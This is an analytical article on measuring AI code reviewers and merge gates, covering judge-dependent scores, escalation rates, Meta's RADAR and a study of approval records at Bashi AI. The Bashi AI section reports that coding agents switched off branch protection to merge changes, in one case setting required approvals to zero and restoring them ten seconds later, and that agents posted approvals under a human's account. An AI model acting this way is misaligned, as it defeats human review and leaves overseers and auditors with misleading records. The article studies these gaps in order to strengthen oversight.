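| Precision | Correct findings ÷ all findings | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Detection of a known defect | Known defects found ÷ all known defects | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Usefulness | Findings worth the reader's attention ÷ all findings | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Share marked wrong | Findings that users mark as incorrect ÷ all findings | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Share acted on | Findings followed by a code change ÷ all findings | 100 of 200 (50%) |

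Four of the five measures divide by the number of findings the reviewer posts, so a reviewer can improve its scores on them by posting only findings it is sure of. Only detection divides by the number of defects.

OpenAI made that trade deliberately. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers stop using a noisy reviewer, so the company accepted somewhat lower detection in return for fewer false alarms. If P is the probability that a finding is correct, its expected value is:

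P × (cost saved) − (cost of checking it) − (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a correct finding saves an hour, checking any finding takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. The finding is then worth posting if P, the probability that it is correct, is above 37.5%. If a correct finding would save ten hours instead, the threshold falls to about 5%. A finding that blocks a merge needs a higher probability than an advisory one, because a false alarm also delays the change.

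### Comments acted on and comments marked wrong

Trębacz and colleagues reported in December 2025 that developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows that developers took many of the comments seriously, but it doesn't measure whether the comments were right. A developer may make a harmless edit because it is quicker than arguing, or may accept a mistaken objection and introduce a bug. A developer may also leave a correct finding for later.

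The figure is even less informative when the author is an agent, because an agent told to resolve every finding will act on nearly all of them, whatever their quality. Counts of "resolved" comments can also include refusals. At Cloudflare, for example, the reviewer treats a finding as resolved if the developer replies "won't fix".

Developers at OpenAI acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by the Codex agent and 53% of its comments on human-written changes. The reviewer may be less accurate on agents' code, or developers may be less inclined to revise that code. Trębacz and colleagues interpret the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on code written by its own underlying model, but they acknowledge that the two groups of changes differ.

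Anthropic reported in March 2026 that its engineers marked less than 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect. This is a share of all findings, including any that nobody rated, and the announcement does not include the number rated. If engineers had rated only 5% of the findings and marked 1% of all findings as incorrect, they would have rejected a fifth of those they rated. In the product's current version, users can click a thumbs-down if a finding is "wrong or noisy", so these ratings do not separate false findings from trivial ones.

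Neither company's figure includes missed defects, because a defect the reviewer misses produces no comment to act on or mark wrong. Anthropic also reported that its reviewer commented on 84% of changes with more than 1,000 changed lines and 31% of those with fewer than 50. The remaining changes could be clean or could contain bugs it overlooked. OpenAI tested detection separately, on problems people had already identified in its code, so the test leaves out defects nobody has noticed. Trębacz and colleagues noted that it also cannot establish whether any new findings are correct, and they warned teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

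In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether acting on comments helps. They turned 234 comments by human reviewers into tests that failed on the original code. A coding agent then revised the code using only an AI reviewer's comments, without seeing the tests, and the researchers ran the tests on the result. The agent passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the tests, depending on which of four AI reviewers had written the comments. Yet two of the researchers read 92 of the AI comments and judged 84% of them useful.

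The gap arises partly because AI reviewers often raise valid points that the human reviewers did not. The tests can also be too narrow, since 82% of them inspect the code's text or structure instead of running it. In one case, a human reviewer and Claude Code both objected to a length limit on a database field. Claude Code suggested a higher limit, but the test required a field type with no limit, so the suggestion got no credit. Claude Code posted about four times as many comments as Codex, but they led to only 1.6 times as many passed tests.

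### The same comments under different judges

Reading thousands of comments by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers often have a language model classify them. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the resulting scores depend on that model. Its main test set contains 174 changes to open-source Python projects, each of which introduced a bug that the project later fixed. A judge model is given a description of the known bug and classifies each review comment as a hit on that bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. Detection is the share of changes with at least one hit, and usefulness is the share of comments that are hits or valid suggestions.

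Three models judged the same comments. The table lists usefulness, then detection, for two OpenAI models that reviewed each change in a single pass and for Google's commercial reviewer.

| Reviewer | Judged by GPT-5.4 | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judged by DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% / 31.0% | 81.7% / 26.4% | 77.8% / 29.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% / 25.9% | 74.8% / 21.3% | 36.6% / 23.0% |
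| Gemini Code Assist | 98.1% / 8.1% | 77.7% / 7.5% | 58.1% / 8.6% |

The share of GPT-5-mini's comments rated useful ranges from 37% to 96% depending on the judge, while the share of known bugs it is credited with finding stays between 21% and 26%. This is probably because judges check detection by comparing a comment with one specific bug, but rate usefulness by deciding what is worth reading. The reviewers also rank differently on the two measures. Averaged over the judges, 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, compared with 69% of GPT-5-mini's, but Gemini Code Assist found only 8% of the known bugs.

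The usefulness rating also depends on the judge's prompt. GPT-5.4 rated 99.1% of GPT-5.2's comments useful with the standard prompt, but only 35.4% of the same comments with a prompt labeled "lenient". The first score is probably so high because the standard prompt tells the judge to choose "noise" only for comments that are really annoying or unhelpful and to call the rest valid.

Even the ranking of two reviewers can depend on the judge. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini could revise their reviews, GPT-5.2 detected more bugs with Claude as the judge (32.2% against 28.2%), but GPT-5-mini detected more with GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek as the judge. These differences are within the margin of error. Revision improved detection for every model tested, whichever judge was used, so Pereira and colleagues recommend comparing reviewers under the same judge instead of relying on absolute scores. They checked only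 Claude against people, and it matched the majority of three experts on 71.7% of 60 comments.

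## Escalation rate and routing by risk

The escalation rate is the share of reviewed changes that a gate passes to a person to decide. Teams escalate changes that a reviewer agent can't judge reliably and changes they want a person to be responsible for, such as edits to payment code. A lower rate saves human reviewers' time, but whether it is safe depends on which changes they no longer see.

### Unneeded and missed escalations

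Suppose a gate reviews 1,000 changes a day and escalates 200 of them, an escalation rate of 20%. Of the 1,000 changes, 60 need human judgement, either because the gate would decide them wrongly or because the team's policy requires it.

| | Needs a person | Does not need a person | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 45 | 155 | 200 |
| Decided by the gate alone | 15 | 785 | 800 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

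The gate escalated 200 changes, and 45 of them (22.5%) needed a person. It failed to escalate 15 of the 60 changes that needed a person (25%). The team has to estimate both percentages because its records contain only the right-hand column.

A team can find out how many escalations were needed by checking whether the human reviewers contributed anything. Stark says that Ona, which sells software for coding agents, spent two weeks tracking changes that the human reviewer approved without adding anything else. These were typically small changes that passed their tests and touched no infrastructure or sensitive code. Ona then wrote a policy for treating such changes as low-risk.

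An approval without comment is weak evidence that a change didn't need human review, because the reviewer may not have looked closely. Vercel, a web-hosting company, reports in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that people had approved more than half of the changes in that codebase without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. A team gets better evidence if it records the gate's provisional verdict on each escalated change and compares it with the person's. If the verdicts differ, the escalation changed the outcome, although the person is not always right.

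Missed escalations are harder to count because nobody looks at them. Jarmak recommends that people check a sample of the unescalated cases, with enough from the groups where the gate is most likely to fail, and then weight the results by each group's share of all unescalated cases. Suppose the 800 unescalated changes are 700 routine and 100 borderline ones. Reviewers check 100 routine changes and find one that needed a person, then check 50 borderline changes and find four. The estimate is 7 missed routine changes and 8 missed borderline ones, for a total of 15. Without weighting, the 5 misses in 150 checks would give an estimate of about 27.

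Vercel tested its gate by category of change. A language model labels each change high-risk or low-risk, and company policy requires people to review every change to security or data integrity. The model labelled 92% of the security changes and 93% of the data-integrity changes high-risk, so by that policy it missed 8% and 7%. It rarely made the opposite error, labelling 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes high-risk. Fewer risky changes may escape review in practice, because fixed rules send any change that touches protected files or at least 100 files to a person, regardless of the model's label.

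Voluntary reviews also need to be counted separately from escalations. Vercel's agent merges 58% of changes without a human reviewer. The other 42% can include voluntary reviews as well as escalations, because engineers can still ask a colleague to review a low-risk change. During the trial, they did so for 43% of low-risk changes.

### From a rate to hours of work

If each escalated change takes ten minutes to review, the 200 changes in the example take about 33 hours a day, more than four people's full working days. If the team can spare only 25 hours a day, it reviews 150 changes and the backlog grows by 50 every day, until reviewers start to hurry or the team loosens the gate.

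Jarmak advises teams to convert a false-alarm rate into a number of cases before they adopt it. A rate of 1% means 10,000 unneeded escalations per million harmless actions. When few cases need a person, unneeded escalations can outnumber needed ones even at a rate this low.

Now suppose the gate ranks the 1,000 changes by estimated risk and escalates the riskiest first. The next table shows the results at different escalation rates, using invented figures for how well the ranking works.

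| Escalation rate | Changes needing a person that were escalated | Share of escalations that were needed | Missed changes among those the gate decided alone | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 of 60 | 36% | 24 of 900 (2.7%) | 17 hours |
| 20% | 45 of 60 | 22.5% | 15 of 800 (1.9%) | 33 hours |
| 50% | 57 of 60 | 11.4% | 3 of 500 (0.6%) | 83 hours |
| 100% | 60 of 60 | 6% | None | 167 hours |

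Raising the escalation rate catches more of the changes that need a person, but each additional catch takes more reviews. The team reviews 11 extra changes for each one that needed a person when the rate rises from 10% to 20%, and 167 when it rises from 50% to 100%.

Two gates' error rates are comparable only at similar escalation rates, as the fourth column shows. The gate makes mistakes on 2.7% of the changes it decides alone in the top row and 0.6% in the third, yet the ranking is equally good in both. It looks more accurate in the third row only because it passes more of the difficult changes to people.

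Escalation also helps only if the person then makes the right decision. During Vercel's trial, one rollback followed an incident caused by a change to the site's redirects. The model had labelled that change high-risk, and a human reviewer had approved it. In the 20% row of the table, reviewers who caught four out of five of the problems escalated to them would stop 36 of the 60, not 45.

Reviewers may catch more problems when they have fewer changes to review. As reviewers' load at Vercel fell from 13 changes a week to just over 5, the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. However, the risk labels may have prompted some of these concerns, and Vercel does not report how many were valid. Jarmak warns, by analogy with industrial automation, that reviewers who see only unusual cases may forget what normal ones look like.

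### How Meta's RADAR routes changes

Meta applies these ideas at a very large scale with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a gate that approves and merges some low-risk changes and leaves the rest to people. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the rise. The share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours also fell over the same period.

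Whether RADAR evaluates a change depends on where the change came from. Many of Meta's automated changes come from codemods, which are programs that make the same kind of edit across a codebase. Others come from RACER, a coding agent that follows "runbooks", which are prompts written in advance for one type of task, such as removing unused code.

| Source of the change | Main conditions for eligibility | Usual risk threshold | Does a language model review each change? |
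|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | Engineers have approved the codemod itself | None | No |
| Codemod that uses a language model | Engineers have vetted its configuration | P20 | Yes |
| RACER runbook | A clean record over the past 60 days and a daily limit on changes | P20, or P50 for trusted runbooks | Yes |
| Human author | Suitable role and experience, and a link to an on-call rota | P5 | Yes |

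The conditions for runbooks are the most detailed. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have caused no production incidents (failures in the live product) and had few reverts and few rejections by people. It must also have merged enough changes to judge its reliability. Meta permanently bars certain runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. Some code is excluded regardless of where the change comes from, including open-source code and code covered by US financial-reporting law.

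A machine-learning model then gives each eligible change a risk score, which predicts how likely the change is to cause a production incident. Meta expresses the threshold as a percentile. At P5, only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk qualify, at P20 the lowest 20%, and at P50 the lowest half. If Meta calculates the percentiles over all its changes, a source whose changes are simpler than average could have far more than half of them pass at P50.

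The risk score is useful only if it beats chance. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), who developed the score, used random selection as the baseline in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*. Holding back a random 10% of changes should catch about 10% of the severe faults. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% catches 60% of the changes that cause incidents.

Next, a language model checks the code for signs of safety, such as added tests, extra logging or formatting, and signs of risk, such as logic errors, security holes or large structural edits. RADAR accepts the change only if every part of it falls into a safe category and the model outputs a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. Adams and colleagues do not report how often verdicts at that confidence are correct, so a score of 8 does not necessarily mean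 an 80% chance of being right.

RADAR also runs fixed validation checks before it merges anything. An approved change from an automated source then waits for an adjustable period, during which a person can still reject it. A change that fails at any stage goes to ordinary human review.

The process is slightly different for changes written by people. An author can merge a change as soon as it passes the checks, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. Changes that pass a stricter set of checks can skip this later review. Deferred reviews complicate the escalation rate because they take a person's time without delaying the change. A team that uses them should count them separately from changes that wait for a decision.

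Teams at Meta can also choose their own thresholds. One organisation sets the risk threshold for automated changes so loosely that it has almost no effect, and relies on the language model instead. Company-wide figures for RADAR therefore combine results from several policies.

### What Meta reported

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 (62%) when Adams and colleagues wrote the paper. On its busiest days it reviewed about 25,000. It approved 60.31% of eligible changes, a rate apparently measured over the most recent seven days, after Meta had relaxed the risk threshold from P25 to P50.

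If the remaining 39.69% all went to people, the escalation rate among eligible changes would be about 40%. On a day with 25,000 changes, people would review about 9,900, which would take roughly 1,650 hours at ten minutes each. Reviewing all 25,000 by hand would take about 4,170 hours. The escalation rate across all of Meta's changes must be higher than 40%, because ineligible changes also go to people, but the paper does not give that rate.

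At Meta, RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. An online explainer, *RADAR* (2026), gives one thirteenth for reverts, but both versions of the paper give one third. The explainer also reports that the approval rate rose from 25% to 60.31%, apparently from a misreading of the P25 threshold as an approval rate.

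The paper does not report the approval rate before Meta relaxed the threshold, so the size of any increase is unknown. It also omits the underlying revert and incident rates. A ratio of one third could mean 1% against 3%, which would be about 3,300 reverts among RADAR's 331,720 merged changes, or 0.1% against 0.3%, which would be about 330.

Adams and colleagues' paper does not show that safety held steady after they relaxed the threshold, as they conclude, because it does not compare failures before and after the switch. The revert and incident ratios they cite cover all 535,290 changes, including those RADAR reviewed under the stricter setting.

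The revert rate also depends on the denominator. The paper calculates reverts "out of RADAR reviewed diffs", but only merged changes can be reverted. If Meta counted reverts only among the changes RADAR merged but divided by all the changes it reviewed, the rate would be too low. Dividing by merged changes would raise the ratio between RADAR's revert rate and the rate for other changes from one third to just over a half, assuming the rate for other changes is already based on merged changes. The reviewed group may instead include changes that RADAR declined and people later merged, in which case the ratio covers more than the automatic approvals.

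### Why easy changes make a gate look safe

RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to fail, so they would probably fail less often than other changes even if its review added nothing. The invented figures below show how selection alone can produce a ratio of one third. The gate takes 4,000 low-risk changes, and people review 2,000 low-risk and 4,000 high-risk ones.

| Who reviewed the changes | Changes | Reverted | Revert rate |
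|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, low-risk | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% |
| People, low-risk | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| People, high-risk | 4,000 | 80 | 2% |
| People, all | 6,000 | 90 | 1.5% |

The gate's revert rate is a third of the human reviewers' overall rate, but the two rates are the same on low-risk changes. The whole difference comes from the 4,000 high-risk changes that only humans reviewed.

The effect is likely to be larger for incidents, because the risk score specifically predicts them. In Meta's example, the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, so the other 90% of changes contain the remaining 40%. Before any review, an unflagged change is therefore about 7% as likely to cause an incident as a flagged one.

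RADAR also selects changes by criteria other than the score. Runbooks qualify partly by having caused no incidents in the past 60 days, and the language model favors edits that don't alter what a program does. These precautions are sensible, and the low incident rate suggests that together they pick out safe changes very well. But we can't tell how much of the ratio of one fiftieth comes from selecting easy changes and how much from detecting faults in them.

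The strongest evidence on that point is in a footnote. Domain experts examined all the incidents linked to RADAR-reviewed changes and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Hindsight usually makes a fault look easier to spot, so their conclusion is more persuasive. But the experts were judging their own company's system, and the paper does not report how they decided or how many incidents there were.

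Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They state that the safety comparison is not a causal estimate, because Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They also note that the mix of eligible changes may have shifted during the rollout. Other updates may also have coincided with the new threshold. They add that reverts and incidents miss some harm, since engineers can fix a fault without either.

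The same selection affects smaller companies' reports. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* (Bates) reports that the messaging-software company Customer.io had no production incidents after 500 changes that its AI approved. Even without selection, zero incidents in 500 changes is compatible with a true incident rate of up to about 0.7%.

PyTorch (2026), in guidance on AI coding for its machine-learning library, announced a plan in May 2026 to build an open-source version of RADAR. The stated aim is to speed up changes that are already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging. Automatic approvals would be available only to maintainers who can already approve changes to the affected files. This would add another form of selection, because a low revert rate would partly reflect the skill of those maintainers. Meta's results also can't be applied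 directly to the open-source version, because RADAR excludes open-source code.

### Comparing changes of equal risk

It is fairer to compare the gate's changes with human-reviewed changes that have similar risk scores. In the example above, those rates are both 0.5% (first and second rows). If the gate's rate were 1%, it would have done worse than people on the same kind of work, even though its overall rate would still be lower than theirs.

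Vercel's trial made a comparison of this kind. Engineers let 671 low-risk changes merge without review, and Vercel reverted none of them. They asked for review of another 513, and Vercel reverted two (0.39%). Before the trial, the revert rate for the whole codebase was 1.7%, more than four times the rate for the reviewed low-risk changes. If Vercel had compared the 671 unreviewed changes only with the codebase-wide rate, most of the apparent benefit would have come from the selection of low-risk changes.

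Vercel's conclusion that skipping review made no measurable difference is accurate, but two reverts are too few to measure much. If review had no effect, both would still fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. Engineers also chose which changes to have reviewed. They may have chosen the ones they were unsure about, which would make skipping review look safer than it was.

Random assignment would remove this problem. Meta could randomly select some of the changes that RADAR is about to approve and have people review them instead. If the true revert rates were 0.5% and 1%, the company would need about 4,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RADAR reviews that many in a day, although reverts take longer to appear. Production incidents are presumably rarer and would need a larger trial.

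Meta has already run experiments on this scale. In one with more than 15,000 changes, Garberson, Mockus and colleagues tested whether suggesting an extra reviewer for the riskiest changes led to more thorough review.

Such a trial would compare RADAR with human review, but it would not show how much the language model adds to the risk score. To measure that, human reviewers could examine changes that passed the risk score but that the model refused, without being told about the refusal. If those changes were defective no more often than the ones the model accepted, its refusals would add work for people without making the merged code safer.

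### Escalation by disagreement

A gate can also escalate a change when two reviewers disagree about it, which requires no separate model of risk. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this rule in a benchmark where coding agents must find and repair security flaws planted in 353 programs. For one patch per program, GPT-5.6-Luna rated the repair from 0 to 100 in two separate calls, each without access to the other's answer. If the ratings differed by more than 20 points, a security expert made the decision.

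The ratings differed by that much for 41 of the 353 patches (11.6%), and the experts judged 29 of those 41 (71%) incomplete. At the same rate, a gate that reviewed 1,000 changes a day would escalate 116, and people would need about 19 hours to review those at ten minutes per change.

Most patches in this benchmark were bad, so the 71% does not show that disagreement singles out bad patches. Even the best agent passed all the tests on only 28% of the programs. A random sample of 41 patches might have contained just as many incomplete ones as the 41 that the experts received. To find out, experts would also have to judge a sample of the other 312 patches, on which the two ratings were close.

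Disagreement may be a good reason to escalate even if it does not predict defects. When two ratings are far apart, at least one is probably wrong, and a person can decide whether to accept or reject the patch. For the 12 patches that the experts did not judge incomplete, a person could have prevented a false rejection.

The rule depends on the two judges making different mistakes. Suppose each judge accepts or rejects a patch and is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of patches and are both wrong on 1%. If they always err on the same patches, they never disagree, and the gate gets 10% wrong without escalating anything. Luo and colleagues used the same model for both ratings, so the judges probably share some errors.

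A limit of 20 points can also miss a disagreement about the verdict. If a gate accepts patches rated 80 or higher, ratings of 72 and 90 lead to opposite decisions but do not trigger a referral. The same limit refers a patch rated 10 and 40, although both judges would reject it. A gate that has to accept or reject should therefore compare the two verdicts as well as the scores.

Tests do not catch every incomplete patch. In a separate count, experts judged 8 of 100 patches incomplete even though they had passed all the tests. Luo and colleagues do not report how many of those eight the disagreement rule had referred.

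## What an approval record proves

Every rate so far depends on records of who approved what. On GitHub, an approval record contains an account, a verdict, a time and the exact version of the code approved. It doesn't show whether the account's owner reviewed the code or made the decision. If Priya's account approved a change, a team would normally conclude that Priya reviewed it and decided to let it in, but Priya may have made the decision and had an agent post it, or an agent using Priya's login may have reviewed and approved the change alone.

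Anyone who calculates a rate from approvals therefore needs to know five things about each one.

| Question | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Which account approved the change? | GitHub's review record |
| Did a person or an agent submit the approval? | Transcripts of the agents' sessions |
| Who decided to accept the change? | Usually nowhere, unless the team writes it down |
| Which version did the approval cover? | The review record, compared with the version that merged |
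| Had the tests passed on that version before the merge? | The start time, finish time and result of each test run |

Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, tried to answer these questions for Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead.

### Account, actor and decider

The account is the login under which GitHub records an action. The actor is the person or agent that carried it out, and the decider is whoever judged that the change should be merged. When a developer reads a colleague's code and clicks "approve", the account belongs to that developer, who is also the actor and the decider. With coding agents, the account's owner, the actor and the decider can all be different.

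One project had language models translate a theorem from quantum complexity theory into a proof that a computer can check. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026) reports that the models generated all the code, yet 83.3% of the project's 2,778 commits (saved edits) list a human account as the author. Only 28.4% list an agent as author or co-author.

Coding tools also differ in how they attribute an agent's work. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four tools. GitHub's Copilot agent lists itself as the author of its commits and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code posts its replies to review comments under the user's account, and only a label in the text shows that an agent wrote them. GitHub also keeps an audit log, separate from the review record, with a field for whether the actor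 was an AI agent. But the log's entry for a submitted review doesn't include the verdict or what the reviewer examined, and the entry expires after 180 days.

Researchers who study public repositories usually have to infer from the account alone whether a person or an agent acted. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) analysed 29,585 changes made with five coding tools. They counted an account as an agent if GitHub labelled it a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "codex". By that test, agents started at least 96% of the changes made with Copilot, Devin and Cursor, while people started at least 95.6% of those made with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. Some of that difference may only reflect which account each tool uses.

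Even when a bot clearly performed the merge, a person may have made the decision. Chung and Hassan found 54 changes that a bot account had merged. In 33 cases a person had reviewed the change first, so the bot probably carried out that person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. A person may have set GitHub to merge them automatically once the tests passed, or an agent may have decided alone, and the logs look the same either way.

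### The records at Bashi AI

Bashi AI makes software that analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. It was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects its customers' data. The audit standard calls for companies to authorise and test changes but doesn't require a second person to review them. Bashi AI chose to use such reviews as its evidence.

The engineering team had three people, Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, all under Manji's GitHub account. Some sessions wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' changes and posted approvals, and another merged changes. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts, so no agent had its own account.

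The study covers the 786 changes that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji searched about 2,240 session files for commands that approve or merge a change and matched each command to the event that followed on GitHub. The event had to occur within ten minutes, or within four hours if a script was waiting for tests to finish. Manji checked 15 approvals and 15 merges by hand and found one wrong match, among the merges. With only 15 approvals checked, the error rate for approvals could still be as high as about 18%.

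From 28 September, when the team began working under its review rule, Manji's account approved 86 changes, not counting those from a bot that updates software libraries. Agents submitted all 86 approvals. The same account carried out 317 merges, and Manji could trace all but seven to agents or their scripts.

### The core gate property

Manji also checked whether each merge had followed the rule, using GitHub's stored records instead of assuming that GitHub had enforced it. A merge has what Manji calls the core gate property if another account approved the exact version that merged and the required tests passed on that same version, both before the merge. The check has five steps:

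1. Find the time of the merge and the last version of the change before it.
2. Collect the approvals that accounts other than the author's submitted before the merge. Leave out any that GitHub has dismissed or that the same reviewer later replaced with a new review.
3. Confirm that at least one of these approvals names the last version.
4. Collect every run of the required tests on that version that started before the merge. If there are none, the merge fails.
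5. Take the run that started last, and confirm that it succeeded and finished before the merge.

One change that merged at 18:06:44 on 14 October has the property. An engineer approved its last version at 17:51:59, and the tests on that version ran from 18:06:05 to 18:06:30. Another change, which merged at 17:16:56 the same day, does not have it. Its tests passed, but they only started at 17:27:29, so the result can't have affected the merge. Its approval was also for an earlier version.

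Step 5 checks only the latest run, so an earlier success can't hide a later failure, but a merge still has the property if an agent reran an unreliable test until it passed. In one change that merged just after the study ended, an engineer found a test that had passed in CI but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine.

The next table gives the results without the library-update bot. During the transition period, the rule was in place, but the team switched off enforcement for some merges while it fixed a security problem.

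| Period | Merges | Approved on the merged version | Tests passed on the merged version | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 (98%) |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 (100%) |

Most set-up merges lack the property because nobody had approved them, and the rule did not yet prevent unapproved merges. The perfect score on the main branch is what GitHub's branch protection should produce when switched on. It confirms that the gate worked as configured, but does not measure the quality of the reviews.

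### Approvals with an unknown decider

For 192 of those 263 merges, the valid approval came from an engineer's account. The other 71 (27%) had only an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, the change carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on it. For those 57, agents had helped write the change and had submitted the approval, but GitHub's records show one colleague approving another's work.

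Manji made the decision for some of these 71 approvals and had an agent relay it, and left the others to agents with instructions to review the code critically. Neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which were which, so the decider of each approval is unknown. If the engineers made every decision that their own accounts posted, a person other than the author approved between 73% and 100% of the merges into the main branch, and better analysis of the same records can't narrow that range.

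Even the 73% depends on what the two engineers told Manji in a survey, because Manji had no transcripts from their machines. One said that review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then the engineer checks the findings and decides whether to post the review. This engineer usually reads "a good part of the diff, but not every line". An approval from this engineer's account therefore means that a person checked an agent's findings and accepted the change, but that person may have missed any problem the agent missed.

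This uncertainty affects several of the measures in earlier sections. If a gate escalates a change to a person and that person's agent answers, the team's records will list a human review. Comparisons between a gate and human reviewers, like the one at Meta, are valid only if people reviewed the changes in the human-review group. And if an account starts to approve more often, as many did in the study of habituation by Yu and colleagues, its owner may have become more lenient or handed the job to an agent.

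The study has weaknesses. Manji directed the agents, had administrator rights over the repository, chose which incidents to report and wrote the paper with Claude's help. The two engineers report to Manji, so they may have held back criticism. The enforced period lasted only two weeks, and the underlying records are private. But the main counts come from GitHub's records and saved commands, so they depend much less on Manji's memory than the description of who made the decisions does. A similar count at a company where each agent has its own account could give very different results.

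### How bad records distort the rates

In the transition period, one of the team's merge scripts read a summary status instead of the result of the required tests. It recorded four changes as passed, although three had failed and the fourth had no test run before it was merged. The script's log would give a pass rate of 59 out of 59 for that period, but if its other entries were right, the true figure was 55 out of 59 (93%). Abdo and Brom's workflow, where the orchestrator logged its own checks, had the same weakness.

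A genuine "pass" on GitHub can also occur without the check approving the change. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check satisfies the rule if its result is "successful", "skipped" or "neutral". Anthropic's Code Review always reports "neutral", so making it a required check does not by itself block a merge when it finds problems. Anyone with write access to a repository can also set a check's result, unless the team has named one app as the only accepted source. At Bashi AI, no required check ended as skipped or neutral.

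The timing of approvals matters just as much. Of the 18 transition merges without the property, 14 received an approval after the merge and four never did. Ignoring the time of each approval would raise the calculated approval rate for that period from 69% to 93%. Agents made 17 of the 18 merges possible by switching off GitHub's enforcement, and the other went into an unprotected branch. In one case, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the setting ten seconds later. GitHub's settings page shows only the current configuration, so anyone who checked it the next day would have seen a working gate.

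Approvals of outdated versions can also inflate the counts. During the set-up period, 127 merges had an approval of some version, but only 105 had one for the version that merged. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals because the code had changed after the review. The dismissed approvals stay visible in each change's history, so an export that included them would list 466 approvals for that period instead of 360.

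Reviewers then have to approve the change again, even if the author agent has only brought it up to date with the main branch. One of the engineers described the effort of re-approving as "close to zero". Suppose a reviewer approves 80 of 100 changes and blocks 20, then re-approves 20 of the 80 after such an update. The acceptance rate per review rises from 80% to 83%, although the reviewer has made no new judgement about the code.

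A conditional approval creates the opposite problem, because the reviewer makes a judgement that the gate does not record. One engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that somebody first fixed a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no category for conditional approvals, so it recorded two ordinary ones, and both changes merged without the fix. An analyst would count these as defects the engineer had missed, although the engineer had found the problem. Conditional approvals also inflate the acceptance rate. If a reviewer approves 80 of 100 changes, 10 of them conditionally, the recorded rate is 80%, but the reviewer was ready to accept only 70% as they stood. Manji advises reviewers to request changes instead of writing conditions into an approval.

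A single rate for a whole repository can mix merges that the gate covers with merges it was never meant to cover. On 14 October, an agent combined a series of eight related changes by merging seven of them into one another's working branches in 58 seconds. Six of those merges lacked the property, because each merge altered the next change in the series before anyone could approve or test the new version. The agent broke no rule, because the team's rule covered only the main and production branches. An engineer approved the combined change again before it reached the main branch. The six merges lower the repository-wide rate to 98%, which is below the rate for the main branch (100%) but far above the rate for merges into working branches (one in seven).

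### Recording who decided

Manji's main proposal is to give agents their own accounts, so that GitHub can apply rules that depend on who did what. For example, Farrag and Saber describe how GitHub stops people from approving changes they asked the Copilot agent to make. If the agent used the person's login, GitHub could not distinguish between them.

Separate accounts are not enough, because an agent's approval can still count. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can let Copilot's approvals count towards the required number. Anyone can see that Copilot submitted such an approval, but it still satisfies the rule. Any GitHub account that can open changes can also submit reviews. Manji therefore proposes that teams require approval from a code owner and list only people as owners, as Anthropic's customer guide also recommends.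 Agents could still write, review and merge changes, but only people could give the required approval or change the protection settings.

A team could instead ask its agents to note who made each decision. Manji points out that such a note is not independent evidence if the agent can write it without the person's involvement. The decision has to arrive through a channel the agent can't use.

SLSA's *Source*, part of an industry framework for protecting software from tampering, sets a similar standard. Its highest level requires two "trusted persons", defined as human, to agree to every change on a protected branch. They must agree to the final version of the change, and their agreement applies only to the branch they reviewed it for. After any lapse in a control, a team has to restart its claim of continuous enforcement from the next version after the control resumes. By that standard, Bashi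 AI could not have claimed continuous review across the transition period, because each merge suspended the rule, however briefly.

Teams can tie approvals to versions by having GitHub dismiss them whenever the code changes. By default, this option is off and branch protection doesn't apply to administrators. GitHub can also require approval from someone other than the last person to edit a change. That might have blocked some of the 71 merges, because Manji's account had made both the last update and the approval. Manji did not test whether GitHub counts such updates as edits.

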